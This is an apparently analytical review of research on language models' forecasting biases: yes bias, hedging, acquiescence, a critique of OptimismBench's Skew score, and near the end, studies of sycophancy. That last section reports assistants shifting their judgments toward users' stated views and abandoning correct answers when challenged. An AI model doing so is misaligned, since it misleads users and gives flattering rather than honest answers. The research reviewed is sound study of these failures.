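When a list of questions covers every possible outcome, though, the direction of the bias is certain. Metaculus created some of the early tournament questions by splitting multiple-choice questions into one yes/no question per option, and found that the bots' probabilities for the options often added up to more than 150%. If there are five options, exactly one happens, so 20% of the questions resolve "yes". A total of 150% means an average forecast of 30%, which is ten percentage points too high whichever option happens. A tournament with many narrow questions will therefore show more yes bias than one with broad questions, even if the same bots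 enter both.

The test doesn't show why the parts are too large. Suppose the correct probabilities are 60% for A, the whole, and 30% each for its parts, B and C. A hedger who moves every forecast halfway to 50% says 55%, 40% and 40%, so the parts add up to 1.45 times the whole. A forecaster with a yes bias who adds ten percentage points to every forecast says 70%, 40% and 40%, which also fails the test but with a smaller ratio of 1.14.

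### A top bot that did not lean

In the fourth quarter of 2024, Phil Godzin's bot was so far ahead of the other 43 that the selection procedure produced a team of one. Metaculus found the bot well calibrated and published enough figures to estimate its mean signed error. Its forecasts averaged 50% on the roughly one-third of events that happened and 24% on the rest. Its overall average was therefore about 33%, the same as the share of events that happened. The standard error for about 100 questions is nearly 5 points, so the bot could still lean modestly toward "yes" or "no", but probably not by 12 points.

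The bot's worst misses were the reverse of the previous quarter's. It forecast between 12% and 23% on five events that happened, while the Pros gave each of them at least 60%. It was also far below the Pros on the five questions where it gained most, all of which resolved "no". Over those ten questions, the bot's forecasts averaged 21% and the Pros' averaged 75%. On each, either the bot's forecast was too low or the Pros' was too high. At least one of these gaps came from bad information rather than bias. The bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company, apparently because it put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion when the company was worth $3.6 trillion.

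This is good evidence about the bot but not about the models it used, because Godzin had probably removed much of their lean toward "yes" himself. He combined three runs of GPT-4o with five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told the models what share of Metaculus questions resolve "yes", and had them answer related questions together so that the probabilities would be consistent. Spiro used a bare prompt with no such help, and GPT-4o's forecasts were 12 points too high. The older questions may account for some of the difference.

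Other researchers at the time found models that predicted "no" too often. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt and colleagues, 2024) reported that models tended to rate most events as unlikely. This scores well on most lists of questions without any skill, because most of the events don't happen. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi and colleagues, 2024) described a system that searched the news before forecasting, and noted that models tended to hedge by avoiding extreme values.

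### Hedging on a list of mostly "no"

Hedging looks like yes bias when most answers are "no", and the share of "no" answers differs widely between these studies. In the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes/no questions in Metaculus's bot tournament resolved "no". Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the roughly 1,500 that resolved from mid-2025 on, always forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.216, which implies that about 32% resolved "yes". (The formula would also allow 68%, but "no" is the usual majority.)

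In the table, one hypothetical hedger answers all these lists. The hedger knows the correct probability of every event but gives a forecast halfway between that probability and 50%.

| Question list | Events that happened | Hedger's average forecast | Hedger's apparent yes bias | Models' measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2023–24 (31 questions) | 45% | 48% | +2 points | +12 points |
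| Metaculus, fourth quarter of 2024 | about 33% | 42% | +8 points | about 0 (top bot) |
| Polymarket, from mid-2025 | about 32% | 41% | +9 points | no signed figure |
| Metaculus, second quarter of 2025 | 20% | 35% | +15 points | no signed figure |

The hedger's apparent bias grows from 2 points to 15 even though it forecasts the same way throughout. It is therefore unsafe to compare models' signed errors across tournaments unless similar shares of the questions resolved "yes".

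The gap between 29% and 12% in the third quarter of 2024 could come from a shift in log-odds, as with yes bias, or from hedging, which keeps forecasts too close to 50%. Forecasts above 50% help to separate the two explanations, because events forecast at 70% would happen only 44% of the time with a shift of that size, but 87% of the time with hedging. Metaculus's description of a curve below the line and the misses at 70 to 75% both favour a shift. However, when Metaculus looked back a quarter later, it described the same team as "underconfident", which suggests hedging. The bots stayed closer to 50% than the Pros did, and they may well have had both faults.

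*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) has clearer evidence from the upper end of the scale. The models it tested were reasonably well calibrated on events they put below 10%, but their forecasts were too high for events they thought likely. Qwen-32B was almost certain of events that happened about half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but events it rated above that happened much less often than it predicted. Hedging would have made the forecasts for likely events too low. Ordinary overconfidence would have made the low forecasts too low as well, and they weren't. GPT-4.1's errors were nearly all upward, so its average forecast must have been too high, though perhaps not by much if it seldom went above 70%. OpenAI's o3 was closer to perfect calibration when researchers asked it directly for a probability.

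Besides the 25 points on technology, Spiro found that the three models' forecasts were on average 17 points too high on society, 12 on health, 8 on economics and 7 on geopolitics. A general yes bias combined with some optimism would produce this pattern if the technology questions were mostly about achievements and the geopolitics questions mostly about conflict. But he didn't classify the events as good or bad, and there were few technology questions.

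His figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the leaked outcomes reduced the measured lean. Every model was within 5 points of the outcome on the 154 flagged questions, so nearly all of the lean must come from the other 414, where it averages about 16 points for GPT-4o, 10 for Claude and 19 for Gemini. These estimates are probably too high, since some of the flagged questions must have been easy rather than leaked. The lean on questions the models truly had to forecast was most likely between these estimates and his overall figures.

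### What the prediction-market studies measured

Prediction markets supply thousands of resolved questions, enough to measure a bias of two or three percentage points toward "yes". But the market studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly published unsigned scores, the kind Cho and Koshiyama criticise, which don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

Li and colleagues gave the models only the question, without news or search. The four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, a little better than the 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. Newer versions were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The main results are Brier scores, and the only remark that bears on the direction of the errors is that the leading models converge on "the same hedged predictions". Hedging probably made the signed error positive on this list of questions,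 but these results don't show whether the models had a yes bias apart from this hedging.

Qwen 7B, the smallest model, scored 0.234, which is worse than always forecasting the base rate. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can't do worse than that, so at least 0.018 of Qwen 7B's score must be calibration error. This corresponds to a typical error of at least 13 percentage points. The score doesn't show whether these errors all had the same sign, which would mean a large lean toward "yes" or "no", or cancelled out and left no lean.

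*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227. The paper describes the models as poorly calibrated compared with superforecasters, whose average calibration error it puts at 3 to 5 points. Li and colleagues summarise the paper's finding as systematic overconfidence. Forecasting researchers use "overconfidence" for forecasts that are too extreme but also, as Schoenegger and colleagues do, for forecasts that are too high, so this summary doesn't establish whether the models forecast "yes" too often.

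A small unsigned calibration error is still useful because it limits how large any tilt can be. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that compares 23 models with market prices. The market's average calibration error was 6.9 points, and every leading model that the paper compares directly with the market had a lower error. If the calculation used the forecast probability of "yes", those models' forecasts were less than 7 points too high or too low on average. That would rule out a tilt as large as GPT-4o's 12 points in Spiro's study, but not a tilt of 5 points, and the two studies used different questions. Despite their better calibration, even GPT-5, which had the best betting returns of these models, would have lost money by betting on its forecasts.

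### Near-parity with the Pros

Metaculus compares bots with Pros using a head-to-head score. If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is 100 × ln(bots' forecast / Pros' forecast). If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities each side gave to "no". Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
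|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

(The last interval follows from the published p-value of 0.935.)

Metaculus introduced multiple-choice and numeric questions in 2025, and the bots did especially badly on multiple choice, so their low scores early that year don't mean that they had got worse. On yes/no questions, they scored −9.8 in the first quarter (48 questions), about the same as in 2024, and −14.8 in the second (55 questions).

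Bots nearly caught up with the Pros in 2026. In the spring tournament, a team of ten bots came within 1.25 points of the Pros over 99 questions (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). By summer the difference had shrunk to 0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot that summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, and he now works with a company that makes one of the agents.

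ForecastBench provides a second line of evidence by comparing models with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced that models had probably reached parity with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputed this. Its response, *Not So Fast*, argues that some systems may be repackaging market prices, and cites the Institute's own earlier analysis of copying, in which GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. If a model copies market prices, its forecasts share any lean the market has and can't show whether the model itself leans towards "yes".

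None of these announcements gives a signed error. For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus published the share of "no" outcomes but no calibration curve for the bots. The only mention of the direction of the error came from a bot maker who had stopped submitting forecasts above 50% to avoid "positive bias that was a major issue". He later regretted this because rival bots answered those questions correctly. The spring 2026 analysis compares accuracy by question type but also gives no signed error.

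The head-to-head scores set a rough limit on how much the bots can overestimate the chance of yes. Suppose the Pros correctly give 20% to each event on a list, and bots with exactly the same knowledge say 30%. When an event happens, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or 40.5 points. When it doesn't, they lose 100 × ln(0.80/0.70), or 13.4 points. Since one event in five happens, they lose an average of only 2.6 points per question. The same calculation gives an average loss of 0.7 points for an overestimate of five percentage points and 5.4 points for an overestimate of fifteen.

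In spring 2026 the bot team scored −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions, the only ones on which yes bias can appear. A ten-point tilt toward yes could account for that entire deficit, but so could slightly worse information with no tilt. Over all 99 questions, the lower end of the interval, −4.87, corresponds to a tilt of about 14 points. The summer score of −0.26 would fit a tilt of 3 points, but the uncertainty allows for a tilt of up to about 17.

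These limits assume that the Pros don't lean toward "yes" or "no" and that the bots know no more than the Pros. A bot that reads more news than any person could might have better information on many questions, lose that advantage by forecasting too high, and still score level with the Pros. Metaculus also gave all its own bots the same instructions, which included the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are. This advice pushes forecasts toward "no" on most questions. A small signed error in 2026 would therefore reflect the combined effect of the models and such instructions, and the models might still lean without them.

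## Do models favour good outcomes, or whatever outcome the question names?

Models' forecasts in the early tests were too high on average, but those tests couldn't show why. The models may have expected things to turn out well, or they may have affirmed whatever outcome the question named. Controlled tests can separate these explanations by rewording a question, or swapping a good outcome for a bad one, while keeping everything else the same. Most published tests change only the wording. OptimismBench does too, even though Cho and Koshiyama built it to detect optimism.

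### Leaning toward "yes" or "no"

Survey researchers look for acquiescence by turning a choice between two options into a question that suggests one of them. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, did this with 176 questions from American opinion polls. One original question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested that it was more united. They asked nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation both versions, 50 times each. The suggested option gained between 2 and 19 percentage points in six models, lost 12 points in another, and did not change significantly in the other two. The average gain across all nine models was about 5 points, roughly half the effect Krosnick reported for people.

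The same models also changed their answers when the researchers scrambled letters inside words, although people can mostly read such words without trouble. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first option up to 29 points less often after scrambling, a much larger change than the 5.5-point increase from the suggestive wording. Tjuatja and colleagues concluded that models don't generally reproduce human response biases.

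Braun objected to the phrase "wouldn't you agree" because a "yes" or "no" in reply can be ambiguous. Braun put 3,394 English, 755 German and 3,453 Polish questions about legal texts to five newer models. The neutral form offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other forms asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. In English, all five models chose the first option less often when choosing it meant answering "yes". Four of the five also seemed to say "no" more often in the disagree form, where "no" expresses agreement. Braun concluded that models favour the word "no", whatever it means, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

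The figures for the disagree form don't support that conclusion. In the neutral form, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times. In the disagree form it answered "no" 1,390 times, which Braun reports as a 190% increase over 479. But "no" now stood for the first option, so 1,390 should be compared with 2,915, which makes it a 52% decrease. By this comparison, all five models chose the first option less often in English when "no" stood for it.

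The neutral form isn't needed to look for a pull toward one word. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the questions "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its two shares of "yes" should add up to 100%. Braun doesn't calculate these totals, but the published counts give them:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126% | 96% | 127% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 120% | 85% | 117% |
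| Gemma 2 27B | 128% | 116% | 107% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 130% | 134% | 162% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 100% | 132% |

Eleven of the 15 totals are above 100%, so these models leaned toward "yes" more often than toward "no". Acquiescence is only one possible explanation. Every prompt listed "Yes" before "No", so the models may have preferred the first answer. Some may also have misread negatively worded questions, answering "yes" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" because they thought the clause was valid.

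Averaging the agree and disagree forms cancels any bias toward the word "yes" and shows how often a model endorsed the statement itself. Llama 3.1 8B endorsed it 54% of the time, compared with 86% for the same option in the neutral form. For GPT-4o the figures are 43% and 63%. These drops are the opposite of acquiescence, although the neutral form always listed that option first, which may have inflated its share. Braun was probably right that the models don't acquiesce as people do on such questions, but the evidence for a general bias toward "no" is weak.

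Models do not all lean the same way on other kinds of question either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" on questions about the logic of probability, while others strongly favour "no".

In moral dilemmas, answering "no" often also means doing nothing, so a model may answer "no" because it favours inaction or because it favours the word itself. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to imitate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas or advise on them. The models usually preferred inaction to action, more strongly than the human participants did. In a second study, with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". Rephrasing a question could therefore change the models' decision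 even when the physical action was the same, which didn't happen with people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both tendencies in more naturalistic dilemmas too. A researcher who asked each question in only one form could not have told a preference for inaction from a preference for "no".

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their moral judgments when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views are invalid because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results.

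### Word, position and verdict

A model may answer "yes" because it favours the word itself, because it favours the option printed first, which is usually "yes", or because it tends to affirm what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three tendencies by putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 1.35 million separate calls. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. Huang also varied which answer came first and, in some versions, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. If a model still prefers to affirm the question when all of these vary independently, neither the word nor the position can be the reason. Huang calls this preference verdict attachment, and it is the closest of the three to acquiescence.

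The models differed in the kind of bias they showed as well as its size. By reversing the question, Huang measured a pull of 0.91 toward "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning off, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its printed position for 0.21, and the model showed no clear verdict attachment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no pull when Huang only reversed the question, but its verdict attachment was 0.42, the largest in the study. This fell to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting. An ordinary reversal test would have ranked Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model and Luna as one of the best, though only Luna had much tendency to affirm.

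These biases were strongest when a model was almost evenly split between answers, and mostly disappeared when it strongly favoured one. A test of easy dilemmas would therefore show little bias even in a susceptible model.

Numerical answers varied less with wording than yes/no answers did. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on scales such as 0 to 100, and combined the ratings into a score from −1 to +1. Switching between equivalent wordings typically changed this score by 0.10 to 0.21, while the biases in yes/no answers reached about 0.9. Free-text answers, which a second model sorted into decisions, also agreed well with the ratings. A strong bias toward "yes" in one-word answers therefore may not appear in stated probabilities, which researchers have to test separately.

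### Sixty scenarios, each asked twice

OptimismBench does test probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate conversation, the chance that the student doesn't. The instructions tell it to ignore whether the outcome would be good or bad. From the two answers, in percent, Cho and Koshiyama calculate a score they call Skew:

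Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

They interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive averages. Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash had the highest, at +16.6, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini at +13.1, Mistral Large at +12.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 at +10.3 and GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest positive score, +4.2. Only Anthropic's larger models scored negative, with Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Its small model, Haiku 4.5, scored +6.1. The margins of error were only two or three points, so none of these averages is likely to be noise.

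The scores were also stable across languages and scenarios. When Cho and Koshiyama compared 17 models in six languages, the standard deviation was 7.2 points between models and 1.5 between languages for the same model. Sonnet 4.6 scored between −9.1 and −7.7 in all six languages, and GPT-5.4 between +9.0 and +11.5. Writing the scenario about "you" or "a close friend" instead of "a person" changed the average score by less than two points. The subject of the scenario explained at most 4% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained more than a third.

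The benchmark also has 15 control questions that state the probability, for example by giving a university's admission rate as 25%. The average offset on these questions was zero. Cho and Koshiyama infer that the distortion arises when a model has to construct a probability itself. That is plausible, but the control can't show whether the distortion is optimism. A model given the 25% rate can repeat it for admission and subtract it from 100 for rejection, so it doesn't need to make an estimate that optimism or acquiescence could distort.

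### What Skew measures

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

The two probabilities now enter the score in the same way, so swapping "good" and "bad" leaves it unchanged. The score therefore can't measure a preference for good outcomes.

To see what it does measure, let t be the true chance of the good outcome, v the model's optimism and a its acquiescence. Optimism moves the two forecasts in opposite directions and acquiescence raises both, so

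P(good) = t + v + a

P(bad) = 100 − t − v + a

Adding these and subtracting 100 gives Skew = 2a, because the true chance and the optimism both cancel. This analysis isn't in the paper, but it follows from the formula.

Suppose the good outcome in every scenario has a true chance of 50%. A model that answers 90% for good outcomes and 10% for bad ones is extremely optimistic, and one that answers 10% and 90% is extremely pessimistic, but both score 0. A model that answers 60% to both questions treats good and bad outcomes alike, yet scores +20. The paper's abstract gives the example of a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which scores −15 and so counts as pessimism. An appendix quotes a real pair of answers from GPT-5.4, which gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. Cho and Koshiyama call these answers pessimistic because the score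 is −8.

Skew can't distinguish optimism from pessimism even when a model distorts only one of the two answers. An optimistic model that overestimates good outcomes by 10 points and is right about bad ones scores +10. A pessimistic model that is right about good outcomes and overestimates bad ones by 10 points gets the same score. The equations cover both cases, because any two errors can be split into a part they share, a, and a part with opposite signs, v. The first model has a = 5 and v = 5, and the second has a = 5 and v = −5.

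The results include something close to the second case. For six models, Cho and Koshiyama publish the average P(good) and P(bad) separately, from a smaller set of runs. Haiku 4.5 averaged about 50% for good outcomes and 56% for bad ones. They describe this as moderate optimism that comes from its answers about bad outcomes, but a model that rates bad outcomes as more likely than good ones is hardly optimistic in the usual sense. They come closer to recognising this with GPT-5.4-mini, whose positive score they say reflects inflation of both answers "rather than directional optimism", but they still list the model as optimistic.

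The separate averages do allow a limited comparison of optimism. Subtracting P(bad) from P(good) and halving the result gives t + v − 50, which removes acquiescence. The true chances are unknown, but they are the same for all models answering the same scenarios, so any difference between two models on this measure is a difference in optimism.

| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | Half of P(good) − P(bad) |
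|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +1.30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −3.30 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −3.75 |

The last column is a new calculation from the published averages. GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet 4.6 differ by 20.8 points in Skew but by only 3.5 points in optimism. Skew counts acquiescence twice, so it is fairer to compare the 3.5 points with half the Skew difference, 10.4 points, which is still about three times as large. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different averages for GPT-5.4-mini (56.7% and 56.4%), which reduce the difference in optimism to 2.9 points.

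By this measure, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which the benchmark labels optimistic, are slightly less optimistic than Sonnet 4.6, which it labels pessimistic. Gaps of a point or less shouldn't count for much, though, because the paper doesn't publish the variation between scenarios needed to calculate a standard error. It also excludes answers of exactly 50% from the averages. Some models gave that answer much more often than others, so their averages may not cover the same questions.

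These numbers can't show whether any of the six models is optimistic compared with reality, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes to check against. All six would be too optimistic if good outcomes happened 40% of the time on average in such scenarios, and too pessimistic if they happened 60% of the time. The paper says that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities but is nearly accurate about risks, because its average for bad outcomes is close to 50%. That follows only if the right average is 50%.

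OptimismBench still usefully measures acquiescence. Half of Skew is the average error per question, and by that measure 14 of the 16 models overestimated the probability of whatever outcome the question named by between 2 and 8 points. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 underestimated it by about 3 and 4 points. If this carried over to a tournament, acquiescence alone would make GPT-5.4's forecasts about 5 points too high on average and Sonnet's slightly too low. Post-training raises the score in some model families and lowers it in others, which is also a result about acquiescence.

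### Opportunities, risks and recommendations

In a smaller test of seven models on ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to other kinds of rating. When models rated how significant a scenario's opportunities and risks were, all seven scored between +16 and +42. When they rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, six scored between −13 and −70, and Mistral Large scored +5.5. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models focus on opportunities when they assess a situation but become cautious when they give advice.

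The sums suggest a different explanation. GPT-5.4 scored +21 on significance, so its ratings for opportunities and risks added up to about 121. It evidently rated both as fairly important, which is consistent because a plan can have large opportunities and large risks. On recommendations GPT-5.4 scored −37, so its ratings added up to about 63. Llama 3.3 70B's added up to only 30, on a scale where 0 means "strongly recommend against" and 100 means "strongly recommend for", so on average it advised against both courses. That may be a kind of caution, but it isn't a preference for the safer choice, which would raise one rating and lower the other.

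The alternatives also weren't exact opposites. In one scenario, a city council could approve a plan for bike lanes in its current form or set it aside for further study, and a sensible adviser might dislike both. The paper also describes the significance test in two incompatible ways, once as ratings from 0 to 100 and once as a list of three factors that the model marks as positive, negative or neutral. These results show that the total of two answers depends heavily on what the question asks for, but not that optimism changes direction.

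### Tests that compare good outcomes with bad ones

A test of optimism has to vary how good the outcome is, or whom it is good for, while holding constant any pull toward the named outcome. *The Futures Too Bright* (Liu and Kirshner, 2024) comes close to this in a forecasting experiment with GPT-4. The model was markedly too positive about what would happen to individual people. The bias diminished when the same task and data were presented as a forecast about something other than a person. Acquiescence should affect both versions equally, so it is a poor explanation for the difference. Other conditions suggested that part of the bias came from GPT-4 building a positive story out of descriptive information.

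This is some of the best evidence for optimism from a controlled test, but it comes from one model, now several generations old. It may also reflect something narrower than general optimism, since a model that has learned to speak kindly of people could make generous forecasts about them without being optimistic about inflation or the weather.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, including optimism. Their method resembles Weinstein's study of students. They described a good or bad situation, then asked the model how likely an unspecified person was to face it, and then how likely the model itself was to. A model was optimistic if it gave itself a higher chance than the person of facing good situations and a lower chance of facing bad ones. They used both good and bad situations and asked about the person and the model in the same way, so acquiescence should largely cancel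 out.

GPT-4o scored 0.14 on a scale from −1 to +1. Under the paper's usual formula, a model would score about that if it gave itself a 58% chance of something good and another person a 50% chance. Optimism is 24th of the 30 biases in a chart apparently ordered by average strength, so it was one of the weaker effects. In a related test, the models were told that a business activity usually succeeds half the time and then estimated their own chance of success. GPT-4o scored 0.15, which suggests it expected to do somewhat better than the stated rate.

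These scores have the same weakness that Harris and colleagues found in Weinstein's method. A language model playing a manager has no future of its own, so the question of how its chances compare with someone else's has no correct answer. In the business test, the prompt sometimes added that the model knew the activity well or would be closely involved, and either could be a fair reason to expect better than average results. Neither test shows that a model's forecasts about the world are too optimistic.

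OptimismBench also contains a more direct hint that models favour good outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of encouraging or discouraging context to each scenario. For the two models they report, including the supposedly pessimistic Sonnet 4.6, encouraging sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while discouraging ones lowered them by 7 to 10. Sharot, Korn and Dolan found a similar asymmetry in people. But Cho and Koshiyama did not match their sentences for strength, so the encouraging ones may simply have been better evidence. For example, keeping several customers through repeated contracts may be stronger evidence that a start-up will succeed than rising expenses are that it will fail.

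None of these studies compares forecasts of good and bad events with what happened. Spiro had outcomes but didn't label his events as good or bad.

### A design that would separate the effects

The missing test would use real events, some good and some bad, and ask of each both whether it will happen and whether it won't. Besides acquiescence (a) and optimism (v), it needs to allow for a third effect (e). A model may overestimate how often things happen rather than stay as they are, however the question is worded.

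The table shows how the effects combine for two events that might concern a founder. Each error is the average forecast minus how often the named outcome occurs, across many such events. In the example, a is 6 points, v is 3 and e is 2.

| Question | Outcome named | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the firm sign the large customer? | Good; something happens | a + v + e | +11 |
| Will the firm fail to sign the large customer? | Bad; nothing happens | a − v − e | +1 |
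| Will a competitor sue the firm? | Bad; something happens | a − v + e | +5 |
| Will the firm avoid a lawsuit? | Good; nothing happens | a + v − e | +7 |

The four errors average 6, which is the acquiescence. The two questions that name a good outcome have an average error of 9, and the 3 points above the overall average are the optimism. The two questions in which something happens have an average error of 8, and the 2 points above the overall average are the tendency to expect events.

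OptimismBench has only the first two rows. Its good outcome is typically something happening, such as the student passing the exam or a shop's online business becoming profitable. (P(good) − P(bad))/2 therefore contains v + e, and the 3.5-point gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet 4.6 may partly reflect different estimates of how often planned events happen. The lower two rows are needed to separate v from e.

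Researchers can measure acquiescence before the outcomes are known, but to measure optimism they need the outcomes of many events. With equal numbers of good and bad events that happen about 35% of the time, the standard error of v is the same as that of the mean signed error for the whole list. It therefore takes about 360 events for an optimism of five points to reach two standard errors, and about 1,000 events for an optimism of three points. Asking each question in two directions removes acquiescence from the estimate, but it doesn't reduce the number of events needed.

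The good and bad events should also be about equally common. Suppose a model hedges by moving every forecast halfway to 50%, and that 20% of the good events happen but 50% of the bad ones do. Its forecasts will be 15 points too high for the good events and correct for the bad ones, which would look like 7.5 points of optimism. Reversing the questions doesn't help, because a model that gives 35% for "Will it happen?" will give 65% for "Will it fail to happen?". Researchers could instead compare good and bad events that the model gave similar probabilities, but matching the lists beforehand is safer.

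Someone also has to decide which events are good, preferably before the outcomes are known and without seeing the forecasts. Many events are hard to label. For example, a cut in interest rates helps borrowers but hurts savers, and an election result pleases one side. Questions about these events could form a neutral group, where v should be close to zero and a and e should be about the same as elsewhere. Forecasting tournaments already collect the outcomes, so they would only need to add the reversed wording and the labels.

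## Do models shift their answers toward what the user wants to hear?

The questions in the tests described so far didn't show what the person asking hoped, feared or believed. Real users often reveal these views, and a sycophantic model shifts its answer toward them, so its forecast can be too high for one user and too low for another.

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that range from agreeing with a false claim to praising too much and holding back criticism. A model can show one of these behaviors without the others. For example, it may praise a founder's plan warmly and still give an honest forecast that the firm will fail.

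### Two users and one firm

Suppose a firm has a 40% chance of surviving for five years. Its founder tells the model she thinks the chance is 70%, and the model answers 55%. An investor says he thinks it is 10%, and the model answers 25%. Each answer is off by 15 percentage points, but their average is 40%, the true chance.

Now suppose both kinds of user ask about each of 100 such firms, of which 40 survive. The mean signed error over the 200 forecasts is zero. The forecasts look only overconfident when grouped into bins, because 40% of the firms survive in both the 25% bin and the 55% bin. The errors point to sycophancy only when they are sorted by the user's view, averaging +15 percentage points for founders and −15 for investors. Most calibration tests can't sort errors this way because their prompts don't include a user's view.

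The errors cancel only if founders and sceptics ask equally often, but founders probably ask about their own firms more often. If founders send 80% of the questions, the average forecast is 49%, and the model looks nine points too optimistic even though it has no separate bias toward optimism.

*AI Pandering* found that ChatGPT gave diverging accounts of politics to personas playing users with different political views. The effect was strongest for the most extreme personas and appeared quickly.

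### The first systematic tests

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including Claude 1.3 and GPT-4. In one test, the assistants commented on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers then added a sentence such as "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem" to the request and had GPT-4 judge whether the comments became more positive. The comments usually became more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and they became more negative when users said they disliked it, although the text was the same.

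In a second test, the researchers challenged the assistants' answers to factual and mathematical questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also asked for a final answer, since an assistant can apologize without changing its answer. The assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one, even when they had stated high confidence at first.

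In a third test, the user suggested an answer before the assistant had given one. When the user wrote "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2's accuracy fell most and GPT-4's fell least.

To find out why, Sharma and colleagues looked at the human preference data that developers use in post-training, in which people choose the better of two replies. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or empathetic. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from the labels. Its accuracy was 71.3% on pairs left out of its training data, about the same as that of a much larger model that Anthropic had trained directly on the data.

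Each feature of a reply changed the chance that people preferred it by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. People also preferred truthful replies, all else being equal. As the researchers selected more strongly for replies that scored highly with Claude 2's preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

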